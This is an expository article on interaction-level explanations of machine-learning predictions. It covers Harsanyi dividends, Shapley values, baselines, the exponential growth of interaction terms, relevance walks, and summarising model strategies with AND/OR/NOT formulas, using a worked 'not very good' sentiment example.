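# Why explanations by feature interactions grow exponentially, and how logical formulas summarise them

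## What is an interaction-level explanation?

An interaction-level explanation splits one prediction of a machine-learning model into numbers for groups of input features, whereas more familiar explanations use numbers for single features only. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that studies why a trained model produced a given output. A feature is one unit of the input that an analyst can keep or remove, such as a word, a region of an image or an atom in a molecule. The prediction is a single score, such as a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive a film review is.

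Most methods in common use are first-order attributions, which give each feature one number. These numbers usually add up to the score. The best known are Shapley values, which come from game theory. SHAP, a popular software package, estimates them. For text, the usual display is a heatmap, which colours each word in the sentence according to its number.

### What one number per word leaves out

"That was not bad" is a positive sentence, although "not" and "bad" both look negative on their own. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) explained a sentiment model's prediction for this sentence in two ways. The first was layer-wise relevance propagation, a first-order method that passes the score backwards through the network's layers. It gave high values to both "not" and "bad", so someone looking at the resulting heatmap could reasonably conclude that the model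 treats each word as a sign of approval. The second method scored combinations of words. "Not" together with "bad" scored high, while either word without the other scored low. The positive prediction therefore depends on the pair, which the heatmap can't show because it has only one value per word.

By 2019, negation had been a standard test case for some years. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, published that year, argues that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the sentiment word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction of this kind needs fixing.

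Repetition causes a different distortion. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a small language model) rated "a bad movie" as negative with confidence 0.9981, and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" as negative with 0.9984. The three extra adjectives raised the confidence by only 0.0003. First-order credit is therefore divided among the four adjectives, and each gets less negative credit than it would alone, though the model responds to "bad" as strongly as before.

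The same problem arises with tabular data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares what a feature adds when all the others have background values with what it adds when they have their actual values. From these two effects, and the effect of the remaining features, it sorts features into six roles, including "standalone", "amplified", "redundant" and "reversed". Across eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different roles, which the SHAP values alone would not have revealed. That share depends on how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

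### Masking and baselines

To find out what "not" and "bad" contribute as a pair, an analyst needs the model's score for each word alone and for both together. Most models cannot run on an input with gaps, so analysts usually mask a feature by replacing it with a neutral baseline value or deleting it. The masked output f(S) is the model's score when only the features in the subset S keep their real values. Three features give eight such inputs, from fully masked to the original, which Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) draw as the corners of a cube in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. By convention, the analyst subtracts the score of the fully masked input from all eight scores, so that f(empty set) = 0. An explanation then accounts for the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

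Much depends on what goes into the gap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate three choices:

- a fixed reference, such as zero, the average value or a blurred image;
- a marginal average, over values drawn from the data without regard to the features that stay;
- a conditional average, over values that go with the features that stay.

Marginal and conditional averages agree only if the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) ranks the fixed reference, the marginal average and the conditional average, in that order, from least to most affected by dependencies between features.

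Each choice has a drawback. A fixed reference needs only one model run per subset, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral value (a neutral age, for example, is hard to define) and that switching between zero, mean and median can change the whole attribution. Marginal replacement can create combinations that never occur, which forces the model to extrapolate. Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic but, as Oh notes, changes the question being answered. A feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it correlates with one that the model uses.

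*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the better a baseline removes information from an image, the faster it moves the image away from the model's training data, and that filling the gap with a generative inpainting model does not solve this. Words are easier to remove because an analyst can delete them, but the unit of deletion matters. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that read table rows as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the token "5" leaves "Age: 0", which makes the entry false instead of missing, so the method deletes the label and value together.

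### The interaction term

The joint effect of two features is the score for the pair minus the score for each feature alone. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) applied this to phrases such as "isn't a bad film", subtracting the scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole. It obtained the scores by decomposing the network's internal computation, whereas masking would have required extra runs. The resulting differences separated negations that turn a phrase positive from those that turn it negative.

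The interaction term extends the subtraction to a subset S of any size:

μ(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T)

Here |S| is the number of features in S, which is also the order of the term. The sign alternates: the masked output of S itself enters with a plus, subsets with one feature fewer enter with a minus, subsets with two fewer enter with a plus, and so on. Written out for the first three orders, with f(empty set) left out because it is zero:

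- μ(i) = f(i)
- μ(i, j) = f(i, j) − f(i) − f(j)
- μ(i, j, k) = f(i, j, k) − f(i, j) − f(i, k) − f(j, k) + f(i) + f(j) + f(k)

The terms added at the end of the third line correct for subtracting too much. The solo effect of feature i appears once in each of f(i, j, k), f(i, j) and f(i, k). Subtracting both pair terms removes this effect twice, so the formula adds it back once.

For any subset L, the terms of all the subsets inside L add up exactly to the masked output f(L), and everything later depends on this property. If we write out the sum in full, each masked output f(T) appears once for every subset S that contains T and lies inside L. Its sign is plus if S has an even number of features beyond T, and minus if odd. If T is smaller than L, some feature x is in L but not in T, and we can pair each S without x with the same S with x added. The two subsets in a pair differ by one feature,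 so their copies of f(T) have opposite signs and cancel. This leaves only f(L), which appears once, with a plus sign, because L is the only subset inside L that contains all of L.

The sum works for every subset, not only for the complete input, so the terms and the masked outputs can each be computed exactly from the other. The baseline can be a real input instead of a blank one. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the same terms to split up the change between two real inputs, such as a loan application and an altered version that gets a better score.

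Each term behaves like a switch. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe it as an AND pattern: the term for eye, nose and mouth in a face-recognition network counts towards the output only when all three are present, and masking any of them removes it. They also prove that μ(S) collects every part of the model's Taylor expansion around the baseline that involves exactly the features in S. (A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of products of its inputs.)

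The terms depend on the choice of baseline, sometimes drastically. A toy model from Sarpong and Commey multiplies two numbers, so it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the interaction term of the pair accounts for the entire output. Against the baseline (1, 0), changing the second input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so that input has a first-order term of 1 and the interaction term is zero. The model and the input are the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to speak of "the" interaction between two features without naming the baseline.

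### "Not very good", worked by hand

The three-word review "not very good" is short enough to work through in full. Schnake and colleagues use the same phrase, and in their trained sentiment model the terms for "not" and "good" together and for all three words together stood out. The scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Positive numbers mean positive sentiment.

| Words kept (S) | Masked output f(S) | Interaction term μ(S) |
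|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 3 |
| not, very | −1 | −1 − (−1) − 0 = 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −2 − (−1) − 3 = −4 |
| very, good | 4 | 4 − 0 − 3 = 1 |
| not, very, good | −2 | −2 − (−1) − (−2) − 4 + (−1) + 0 + 3 = −1 |

The seven terms add up to −1 + 0 + 3 + 0 − 4 + 1 − 1 = −2, the score of the full phrase. The terms within a smaller subset also add up to that subset's score. For {very, good}, they are 0, 3 and 1, which make 4. Each further word would roughly double the length of the table.

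The largest term in magnitude is −4, for the pair "not" and "good". If the model only added the scores of the individual words, "not good" would score −1 + 3 = 2. It scores −2, and the −4 accounts for the difference. "Very" has no effect alone but adds 1 when combined with "good". The term of −1 for all three words cancels this increase, so "not very good" scores the same as "not good".

Some authors use "interaction" for a different quantity. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) scores a group of words by placing it in an otherwise blank input and subtracting the score of the blank. Its example is {very, bad} in the phrase "not very bad". This score is the masked output f(S), not μ(S). For {very, good} in the table, it would be 4, of which 3 points come from "good" alone.

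### From terms to Shapley values

Interaction terms come from cooperative game theory, which studies groups of players who earn something together. A coalition is any subset of the players, and its worth is what it can earn without the others. According to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015), Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the total among the players, and in 1959 John Harsanyi introduced a "dividend" for each coalition, positive or negative, for its members to share. If we replace players with features and worths with masked outputs, Harsanyi's dividend is μ(S). Researchers who study explanations also call it a Möbius coefficient or a multi-order term.

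Harsanyi showed that if the members of every coalition share its dividend equally, each player receives their Shapley value. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) describes the rule for two players, in which each keeps what he could earn alone and the two divide the surplus equally. This surplus is the order-two term.

Equal shares follow from Shapley's axioms, by an argument that Sarpong and Commey recount. Suppose a model's output consisted of a single AND switch over a set S of features. A feature outside S never changes the output, so one axiom gives it zero. The features in S are interchangeable, so another axiom gives them equal amounts. The amounts must add up to the output, so each feature in S gets 1/|S| of it. Any set of masked outputs is a sum of such switches, with the interaction terms as their sizes. The last axiom requires the attribution of a sum to be the sum of the attributions,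 so the axioms together allow only one attribution.

For "not very good" the shares are:

- not: −1 + 0/2 − 4/2 − 1/3 = −3.33
- very: 0 + 0/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.17
- good: 3 − 4/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 1.17

The values add up to −2, as they should. The value for "good", 1.17, suggests a mildly positive word, but the model never treats "good" that way. Alone, "good" contributes 3, while in the full phrase it lowers the score from −1 to −2. The 1.17 is an average over situations in which the word has opposite effects. Oh's scheme would label "good" as reversed and "not" as amplified, since the effect of "not" grows from −1 alone to −6 in the full phrase. However, it would label "very" as inactive, because the two nonzero terms that involve "very" cancel in the full phrase and a single label per feature cannot show them separately.

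A second model shows what Shapley values leave out. It assigns −3.33 to "not", 0.17 to "very" and 1.17 to "good", and adds them up. It has no interactions, yet its Shapley values for this phrase are the same as the first model's. Without "good", the first model scores "not very" at −1, and the second scores it at about −3.17. The first model reverses a positive word when it appears with a negation, whereas the second only gives "not" a large negative weight.

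Other first-order methods divide the same terms by different rules. Deng and colleagues show that fourteen of them amount to different ways of sharing out solo and joint effects among the features. In their example, a scene classifier's score for "study room" is 3 if a book is present, plus 2 if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present. The book's Shapley value is 3 + 2/3. Occlusion, which deletes one feature and records the drop in the score, gives the book 3 + 2, and gives the desk and the lamp that same 2 each. For "not very good", occlusion gives the three words −6, 0 and −1. These add up to −7, although the score is −2, because occlusion counts each pair term twice and the three-word term three times.

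Some researchers accept the interaction terms but object to sharing them equally. Belahcen and Mussard consider a loan applicant who opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. They argue that if the joint benefit starts to build only once the account exists, the account deserves more than half of it. Their alternative follows the model through intermediate values between the two inputs, and on a German credit dataset it changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. The objection is strongest for quantities that can change by degrees. A word is either in the sentence or not, so there are no intermediate values to examine. Even a better division would still produce one number per feature, so the −4 that belongs to "not" and "good" together would still be split between two totals.

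### AND, OR and NOT

The interaction terms keep that −4 in a single term, but they express everything through AND. People also describe a model's strategy in other ways, such as saying that it responds to "good" unless "not" is present, or that it responds to either of two insults. These descriptions need NOT and OR. Below, connectives are in capitals and input words are in quotation marks, since "not" can be either.

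A formula is a statement about which features are present, and it is true on some subsets of features and false on others. "Not" AND "good" is true when both words are present. "Not" OR "good" is true when at least one of the words is present. NOT "good" is true when "good" is absent. A later step gives each formula a score built from the interaction terms.

AND and NOT are enough to express every logical relation between features, a property that logicians call functional completeness. To prove this, note that a relation is determined by the subsets of features on which it holds. For each of those subsets, we can write an AND of all the features in it and the NOT of each feature missing from it. This description is true only on that subset. Joining the descriptions with OR gives the relation. (A relation that holds nowhere can be written as "good" AND NOT "good".) We can then replace each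 OR using AND and NOT, because "A OR B" means the same as "NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)". At least one of the two is present exactly when they are not both absent.

A formula that uses only AND and OR, however long, cannot switch from true to false when more features join the subset. A single feature, taken as a statement, stays true as features are added, and combining such statements with AND or OR preserves this property. Negation needs a formula that can become false, which requires NOT. In the worked example, the score falls from 3 to −2 when "not" joins "good". The formula "good" AND NOT "not" matches this change because it is true on {good} and false on {not, good}.

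Interaction terms don't need NOT only because they can be negative. If the relation "good" AND NOT "not" has the value 1 where it is true and 0 elsewhere, its terms are 1 for "good" and −1 for the pair. The terms for "bad" OR "awful" are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, which avoids counting the same complaint twice. A pair term of −1 can therefore mean that one word switches another off or that two words duplicate each other. Oh reports the same ambiguity for pairwise Shapley interaction values. A formula with NOT distinguishes the two cases. Earlier methods for explaining trained models scored ANDs, and some scored ORs. Schnake and colleagues chose AND and NOT so that their formulas could express any relation.

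## Why does each added feature double the number of terms?

The phrase "not very good" has eight subsets of words, counting the empty one. If someone adds "film" at the end, those eight subsets are all still there, and each also appears a second time with "film" in it, which makes sixteen. Every further feature does the same, because it can be either in or out of each subset that existed before. So n features have 2^n subsets, and each subset has its own interaction term. (The term of the empty set is zero by convention, which leaves 2^n − 1 that can differ from zero.)

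| Features | Subsets | Time at 1,000 model runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^19 years |

Most of these subsets are of middling size. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, but 184,756 groups of ten.

The doubling also shows up in the values of the terms. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives a recursive rule in which the term for S with feature i added equals the term for S when i is always present, minus the term for S when i is always masked. In the worked example, "good" changes the score by −1 when "not" is present and by 3 when it is masked, so the pair's term is −1 − 3 = −4. Adding "film" leaves the eight old terms unchanged, since deleting "film" restores the old phrase. Each of the eight new terms is the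 amount by which "film" changes an old one. Many of them may be zero, but in general an analyst has to run the model to find out.

### Why no exact rewriting is shorter

Any other exact decomposition would need just as many terms, because the masked outputs can vary independently. For any assignment of scores to the subsets of features, some model produces exactly those scores, such as a lookup table that stores one score for each subset.

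Suppose each of the seven masked outputs of "not very good" is a whole number from −5 to 4. Each output then has ten possible values, so there are 10^7 possible tables. A six-digit code has only 10^6 values, so some tables would share a code and could not be recovered from it. Seven outputs therefore need seven digits, and by the same argument, n features need 2^n − 1 digits.

Linear algebra gives the same count, because the possible tables form a space with 2^n − 1 dimensions. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) treats the AND switches, which game theorists call unanimity games, as a basis of this space and the dividends as coordinates. A different basis would change the coordinates but not their number. There are only n Shapley values, so two quite different models of "not very good" could share them.

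Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, accept this limit for arbitrary functions, but point out that the functions people want to explain have structure. Known structure can greatly reduce the work. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) considers models in which each feature multiplies the score by a fixed factor, so that f(S) is the product of the factors in S, minus 1. The interaction term of S is then the product of (factor − 1) over its features. With factors 2 and 3, the masked outputs are 1 and 2 for the single features and 5 for the pair, and the corresponding terms are 1, 2 and 2. The n factors determine all 2^n − 1 terms, even though every term can be nonzero.

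Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as connections. Each layer updates an atom using its neighbours, so after three layers an atom's internal representation depends only on the neighbourhood of atoms at most three bonds away. If the network then combines the atoms linearly, any group of atoms that does not fit inside a single neighbourhood has a term of exactly zero. For one molecule with 30 atoms, this reduced the number of model runs from about a billion to 7,693. The guarantee depends on the linear final step. When the last stage was a deep network, interactions were no longer confined to the neighbourhoods.

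### Runs, arithmetic and reading

The 2^n terms create three separate problems, and a shortcut for one may not help with the others. Running the model is usually the biggest problem, since masking needs one run per subset of features. Kang and colleagues give the example of an 8,000-word prompt, which would take 2^8000 runs.

Computing μ(S) for every subset takes fewer operations than the definition suggests. Applying the definition to each subset in turn adds up 3^n signed scores, because each feature can be in both S and T, in S only, or in neither. *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 2013) gives a faster method for the same sums in the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, a way of combining uncertain evidence. The method takes the features one at a time. For every subset that contains the current feature, it subtracts the current entry of the same subset without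 that feature from the subset's own entry. Half of all subsets contain any given feature, so the total is n · 2^(n−1) subtractions.

| Words kept | Start: f(S) | After "not" | After "very" | After "good": μ(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| not, very | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| very, good | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
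| not, very, good | −2 | −6 | −1 | −1 |

In the row for "not" and "good", the first pass subtracts the 3 for "good" from −2, giving −5. The second pass skips the row because it does not contain "very", and the third subtracts the −1 for "not", giving −4. The whole table takes twelve subtractions, some of which only subtract the empty set's zero.

For 20 features, Kennes and Smets count about 10 million operations, compared with 3 billion for the direct method. They also prove that no algorithm of the type they consider needs fewer additions than theirs for the reverse task, adding terms up into scores. An ordinary laptop can do 10 million subtractions in well under a second, so for most models the arithmetic takes very little time compared with the model runs.

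Faster computers do not shorten the time a person needs to read the terms. Someone who spent one second on each term for a 20-word sentence would need twelve days without a break. The multiplicative model above takes little computation, but its explanation, written out as interaction terms, is as long as any other model's.

### Capping the order

A common way to shorten the list is to keep only the terms up to a certain order. With 100 features and a cap of four, this leaves 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 = 4,087,976 subsets, compared with about 10^30 without the cap. Going from 100 to 200 features multiplies the capped count by about 16 but squares the full count.

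Four million runs are still a lot for a large model, and four million terms are far too many to read. The cap also means that the terms describe how the model behaves on nearly empty inputs. Each term depends only on the masked outputs of the subsets inside it, so every run except the original prediction keeps at most four of the 100 features. Schnake and colleagues use a cap of four to limit computation when they search for the formula that best summarises a prediction, so a pattern that appears only when five words occur together cannot influence their search.

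The kept terms also may not add up to the prediction. The prediction for "not very good" is −2, but the first-order terms add up to 2, which has the wrong sign. Adding the pairs brings the total to −1, and only the three-word term brings it to −2. The gap can be as large as the prediction itself. For example, a model that outputs 1 when all five features are present, and 0 otherwise, has a single nonzero term, of order five, so capping the order at four removes the only nonzero term.

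Some methods restore the total by moving the missing amounts into the terms that remain. Muschalik and colleagues describe a family of these methods, called Shapley interactions, in which the user chooses the highest order. At order one they are Shapley values, at order n they are the interaction terms, and at every order they add up to the prediction. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) notes that one member of the family, the k-Shapley values, needs a correction because it would otherwise count effects above the chosen order more than once.

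The Shapley-Taylor index is easier to follow by hand. It leaves terms below the cap unchanged and divides each term above the cap equally among the subsets of the capped size inside it. With a cap of two, each pair in "not very good" receives a third of the three-word term of −1. The term for "not" and "good" goes from −4 to −4.33, "very" and "good" from 1 to 0.67, and "not" and "very" from 0 to −0.33. The terms now add up to the correct total of −2. However, "not" and "very" now have a joint effect, even though they have none when "good" is deleted.

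Another option is to assume that the model itself has no interactions above the cap. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) makes this assumption to estimate Shapley values. For 100 features, this leaves 5,050 numbers with a cap of two and 166,750 with a cap of three. Herren and colleagues caution that people rarely know exactly which interactions are zero. They adapt an older check that adds terms order by order until they account for a chosen share of the variation in the model's output. If the check does not stop early, higher orders matter and the cap is unsafe.

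Kang and colleagues computed every term for three kinds of model with about 20 features each (a cancer classifier, a sentiment model and a question-answering model), and found that low orders were enough in nearly all cases. This is encouraging, but 20 features is roughly the most for which anyone can compute every term and make that comparison. For an arbitrary model with 100 features, a cap of four might leave out important terms.

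### Walks through the network

Masking treats the model as a closed box, but interaction terms can also be computed from inside the network with layer-wise relevance propagation. The first-order version merges all the relevance that reaches a feature on the way back through the layers, so it loses the individual routes. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores each route separately. A route, or walk, consists of one node at the input and one at every layer after it. Schnake and colleagues later applied the idea to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, where every word can draw on every other at each layer.

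A walk through L layers has L + 1 positions. If any feature can follow any other, or itself, n features give n^(L+1) walks. Three words and two layers give 27 walks. Three words in BERT, a language model with twelve layers, give 3^13 = 1,594,323 walks, even though the phrase has only seven interaction terms. The number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth, and in the original method each walk needs its own forward and backward pass.

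To turn walks into interaction terms, Schnake and colleagues group them by the set of features they visit. In the two-layer case, the walk not–not–not belongs to {not}, while not–good–not and good–good–not both belong to {not, good}. Of the 27 walks, there is one for each single word, six for each pair, and six for the full phrase. The term of a subset is the total score of its group. Every walk is in exactly one group, so the terms add up to the total score of all the walks. Ideally this total equals the prediction, although bias constants inside the network can absorb part of the score.

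Depth also limits the order of the terms. A walk through a two-layer network has three positions, so it can visit at most three words, and the network has no terms above order three under this definition. Unlike a limit that an analyst chooses, this one removes nothing from the total.

The two sources of terms have the same structure. Let R(S), the subset relevance, be the total score of all walks that never leave S. Schnake and colleagues prove that if R(S) takes the place of the masked output f(S), the Harsanyi dividends are exactly the group totals:

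sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · R(T) = total score of the walks that visit every feature in S and no others

The proof starts with single features and works up to larger sets. For one feature, the dividend and the group total both equal the score of the only walk that stays there. For a larger set S, each walk inside S belongs to the group of exactly one subset, the set of features it visits, so the group totals of all the subsets add up to R(S). The dividends of those subsets also add up to R(S). If the dividends and group totals agree on every smaller subset, they must therefore agree on S too. For example, suppose the walks that stay on "not" score −1, those that stay on "good" score 3, and the mixed walks total −4. R then has the same values as the masked outputs in the worked example, so the pair's dividend is again −4, which is the total of the mixed walks.

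The lemma does not show that R(S) equals f(S). GNN-LRP computes walk scores with the whole input present, whereas masking reruns the model with part of the input removed. Schnake and colleagues concede that in a nonlinear network a walk's score does not depend only on the features it visits, though they regard assuming that it does as a good approximation. The two approaches can therefore give different terms for the same sentence.

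There is indirect evidence that R(S) is a reasonable stand-in. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues used it to decide which parts of an input to restore first in order to raise the model's output quickly. On an image classifier, the output averaged 14.04 as parts were restored, against 13.18 for first-order propagation and 7.90 for a random order. On a sentiment model, the gain over first-order propagation was smaller (20.05 against 19.58), and another method, GNNExplainer, scored higher, at 20.23. A good ranking is weaker evidence than a match with the masked outputs would be.

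### Adding up walks without listing them

In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) use the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), to compute R(S) without listing all the walks inside S. They add together walks that share the same lower part before continuing the calculation downwards.

The procedure starts at the top layer with the relevance of each feature in S. At each lower layer, for each feature in S, it adds up the shares of relevance that come from features of S in the layer above, and passes down only this sum. It leaves out relevance from features outside S. At the input, the sums for all features in S add up to R(S). Xiong and colleagues compare this to a particle that moves at random from layer to layer. One can find the probability that the particle never leaves S by updating the probabilities layer by layer, without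 tracing each path. The comparison is only formal, since relevance, unlike probability, can be negative.

Message passing reduces the number of steps from the order of |S|^L to L · |S|². For three words and twelve layers, it needs about a hundred transfers between words, while a full list would contain 1.6 million walks. In timing tests on subsets of five nodes, the computation for a seven-layer network took 142 seconds with the full list and less than 0.01 seconds with message passing. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a related algorithm that finds the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time.

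With message passing, the computation no longer grows exponentially with depth, but it still does with the number of features. One pass gives R(S) for one subset and takes about as much computation as running the model forwards and backwards once. A complete set of interaction terms for 20 words still needs R(S) for about a million subsets.

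## Why does reading the terms one by one not reveal the model's strategy?

Schnake and colleagues use logical formulas because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially, which makes it hard to work out a model's strategy from their values. Even a short list takes effort to interpret. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *SPEX* that returns only a small set of interactions, but they still list slow manual parsing among its limitations.

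Besides being long, the list is hard to interpret because each interaction term is an AND of features. Any other kind of rule has to be written as a sum of ANDs, so a rule that takes one line to state can need hundreds of terms, none of which resembles the rule.

### NOT, OR and exclusive OR as sums of ANDs

A rule's terms come from writing it as a polynomial, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. "A AND B" becomes the product ab, and "NOT B" becomes 1 − b. Once the brackets are multiplied out, the number in front of each product is the interaction term of the features in it. Every rule has exactly one such expansion. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) uses the same kind of polynomial to prove how large a logic circuit must be, by following single products through the circuit.

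Written as a sum of interactions, "A AND NOT B" becomes a(1 − b) = a − ab, with +1 on A and −1 on A and B together. Each further exception doubles the number of terms. "A, unless B or C" becomes a(1 − b)(1 − c) = a − ab − ac + abc, and a rule with ten exceptions has 1,024 terms. When all three features are present, the +1 on abc corrects for subtracting twice and brings the output to 0. Read alone, that +1 could wrongly suggest that the model rewards the combination.

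A term of zero can also mislead, because the elements in its set may still affect the output. *Hypergraph Pattern Machine* (2026) gives the example of a rule on three elements, "a AND NOT c", which holds only for {a} and {a, b}. The term for all three elements is zero, yet adding a to {b} makes the rule hold, and then adding c makes it fail.

An OR spreads across more terms. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. An OR is false only when all its features are absent, so it equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)…, with one bracket per feature. Two features give a + b − ab, and three give a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc. In general, every non-empty subset of the features gets a term, with coefficient +1 if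 the subset's size is odd and −1 if it is even.

An OR of m features has 2^m − 1 terms. For a review with ten complaints, any one of which would be enough, there are 512 terms of +1 and 511 of −1, which add up to 1. Sorting by size does not help because all the terms have the same magnitude, so a threshold keeps either all of them or none. Keeping only the terms with at most four features gives 10 − 45 + 120 − 210 = −125, while the model's output is 1. Li and Zhang avoid the problem by adding OR switches as a second kind of term, so the whole rule takes one term.

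An exclusive OR is true when an odd number of its features are present. For two features a and b, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, it equals a + b − 2ab. The formula for more features uses a factor 1 − 2a for each feature a, which is 1 if the feature is absent and −1 if it is present. The product of these factors is 1 when an even number of features are present and −1 when an odd number are, so the exclusive OR equals (1 − product)/2. Multiplying this out gives each non-empty subset T of the features the coefficient (−2)^(|T|−1).

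With ten features, the term for all ten together is −512, although the output is always 0 or 1. The positive terms add up to 14,762 and the negative ones to −14,762, which leaves the correct output of 0.

The list is just as long if the model follows the rule only roughly. Suppose the score, whatever its size, is positive when an odd number of features is present and negative when a nonzero even number is present. The alternating signs in the definition of μ(S) then match the signs of the outputs, so nothing in the sum cancels and no term can be zero. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* proves a similar result for inputs coded as 1 and 2.

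Double negation is a small example of this in ordinary language. Kang, Butler and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose that "impress" is worth 1 and that "never" and "fails" each reverse its sign. The terms are then 1 for "impress", −2 for "impress" with either of the other two words, and 4 for all three. The largest term is four times the sentence's score of 1. Each word's Shapley value is one third, so "never" and "fails" look like mild praise. Kang, Butler and colleagues report that first-order methods do give both words positive credit in a real sentiment model.

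### When several rules share a term

Different rules can contribute to the same term. The scores for "not very good" fit the following description exactly:

- 3 for "good" AND NOT "not"
- 1 for "very" AND "good" AND NOT "not"
- −1 for "not"
- −1 for "not" AND "good"

Here the −4 for "not" and "good" combines −3 from switching off the 3 points for "good" with −1 from a separate penalty for the pair. A reader can't recover this split from the −4 alone.

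Contributions can also cancel completely. A model that gives 1 point for "A OR B" and another for "A AND B" has terms of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for their interaction, the same as a model that simply adds one point per feature. The two models agree on every masked input, so no method based on masking can distinguish their computations. "Strategy" can therefore only mean the pattern of outputs, and the same pattern can have several correct descriptions.

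The sign of a pair term does not help much either, because a negative value can mean duplication or negation. For a photograph of a dog with a basketball, Kang, Butler and colleagues interpret negative interactions between parts of the dog as redundancy. That interpretation would be wrong for "not" and "good", where the first word negates the second.

### Effects that disappear in the full input

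A term μ(S) describes what happens when only the features in S are present. In the complete input, the terms of all larger subsets containing S are also active, so we have to add them to μ(S) to get the joint effect of S. For a pair, the result equals the full score, minus the score without the first feature, minus the score without the second, plus the score without both. Schnake and colleagues use this sum as one way to score an AND.

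| Words | Own term | Own term plus all supersets |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −6 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | −1 |
| not, very | 0 | −1 |
| not, good | −4 | −5 |
| very, good | 1 | 0 |
| not, very, good | −1 | −1 |

For single words, the right column repeats the occlusion scores. "Very good" has a term of 1, but its joint effect in the full phrase is zero. The pair "not" and "very" has no term of its own but has an effect of −1 in the full phrase, because "not" removes the boost that "very" would give to "good".

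Each of the ten complaints has a term of +1, but the terms for the 511 larger sets that contain it add up to −1 and cancel it completely. The total is zero because deleting one complaint doesn't change the model's output when the other nine remain. The same cancellation occurs for every group of complaints except the complete set of ten.

Which column to use depends on whether the reader wants to know what a combination does on its own (left) or what it does in this sentence (right). A reader who concludes from a large term that the combination drove the prediction is using the left column to answer a question about this sentence.

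### How noise grows with the order

So far the masked outputs have been exact. In practice they can contain random error, for instance when an analyst estimates them by averaging over sampled background values. A term of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. Independent errors do not cancel under subtraction, because their variances add up whatever the signs. If each output has an error variance of σ², the term has a variance of 2^k σ². (Shifting the scores so that f(empty set) = 0 makes no difference, since equal numbers of outputs enter with plus and minus.)

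| Order of the term | Outputs in the sum | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 σ |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 σ |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 σ |

In the worked example, errors of 0.1 in each output would give the three-word term of −1 a tolerable error of about 0.28. A ten-word term would have an error of 3.2, which is larger than the entire term for "good".

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that such noise can fill the list with nonzero terms. They call a term salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest one. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and σ is 1% of the largest term. With ten features, noise would push more than a third of the 252 order-five terms over the threshold even if the model had no interactions of that order.

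More sampling reduces the error, but an analyst needs 1,024 times as many samples for every output to make an order-ten term as precise as a single masked output was with the original number. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) reduce the error of pairwise differences by using the same background samples for all four subsets involved, so that shared errors cancel. This is guaranteed to help only if the errors of neighbouring subsets are sufficiently correlated. Kang, Butler and colleagues switch to a Fourier transform, which does not amplify noise in this way. They report that noise amplification made an earlier algorithm based on AND terms fail in practice.

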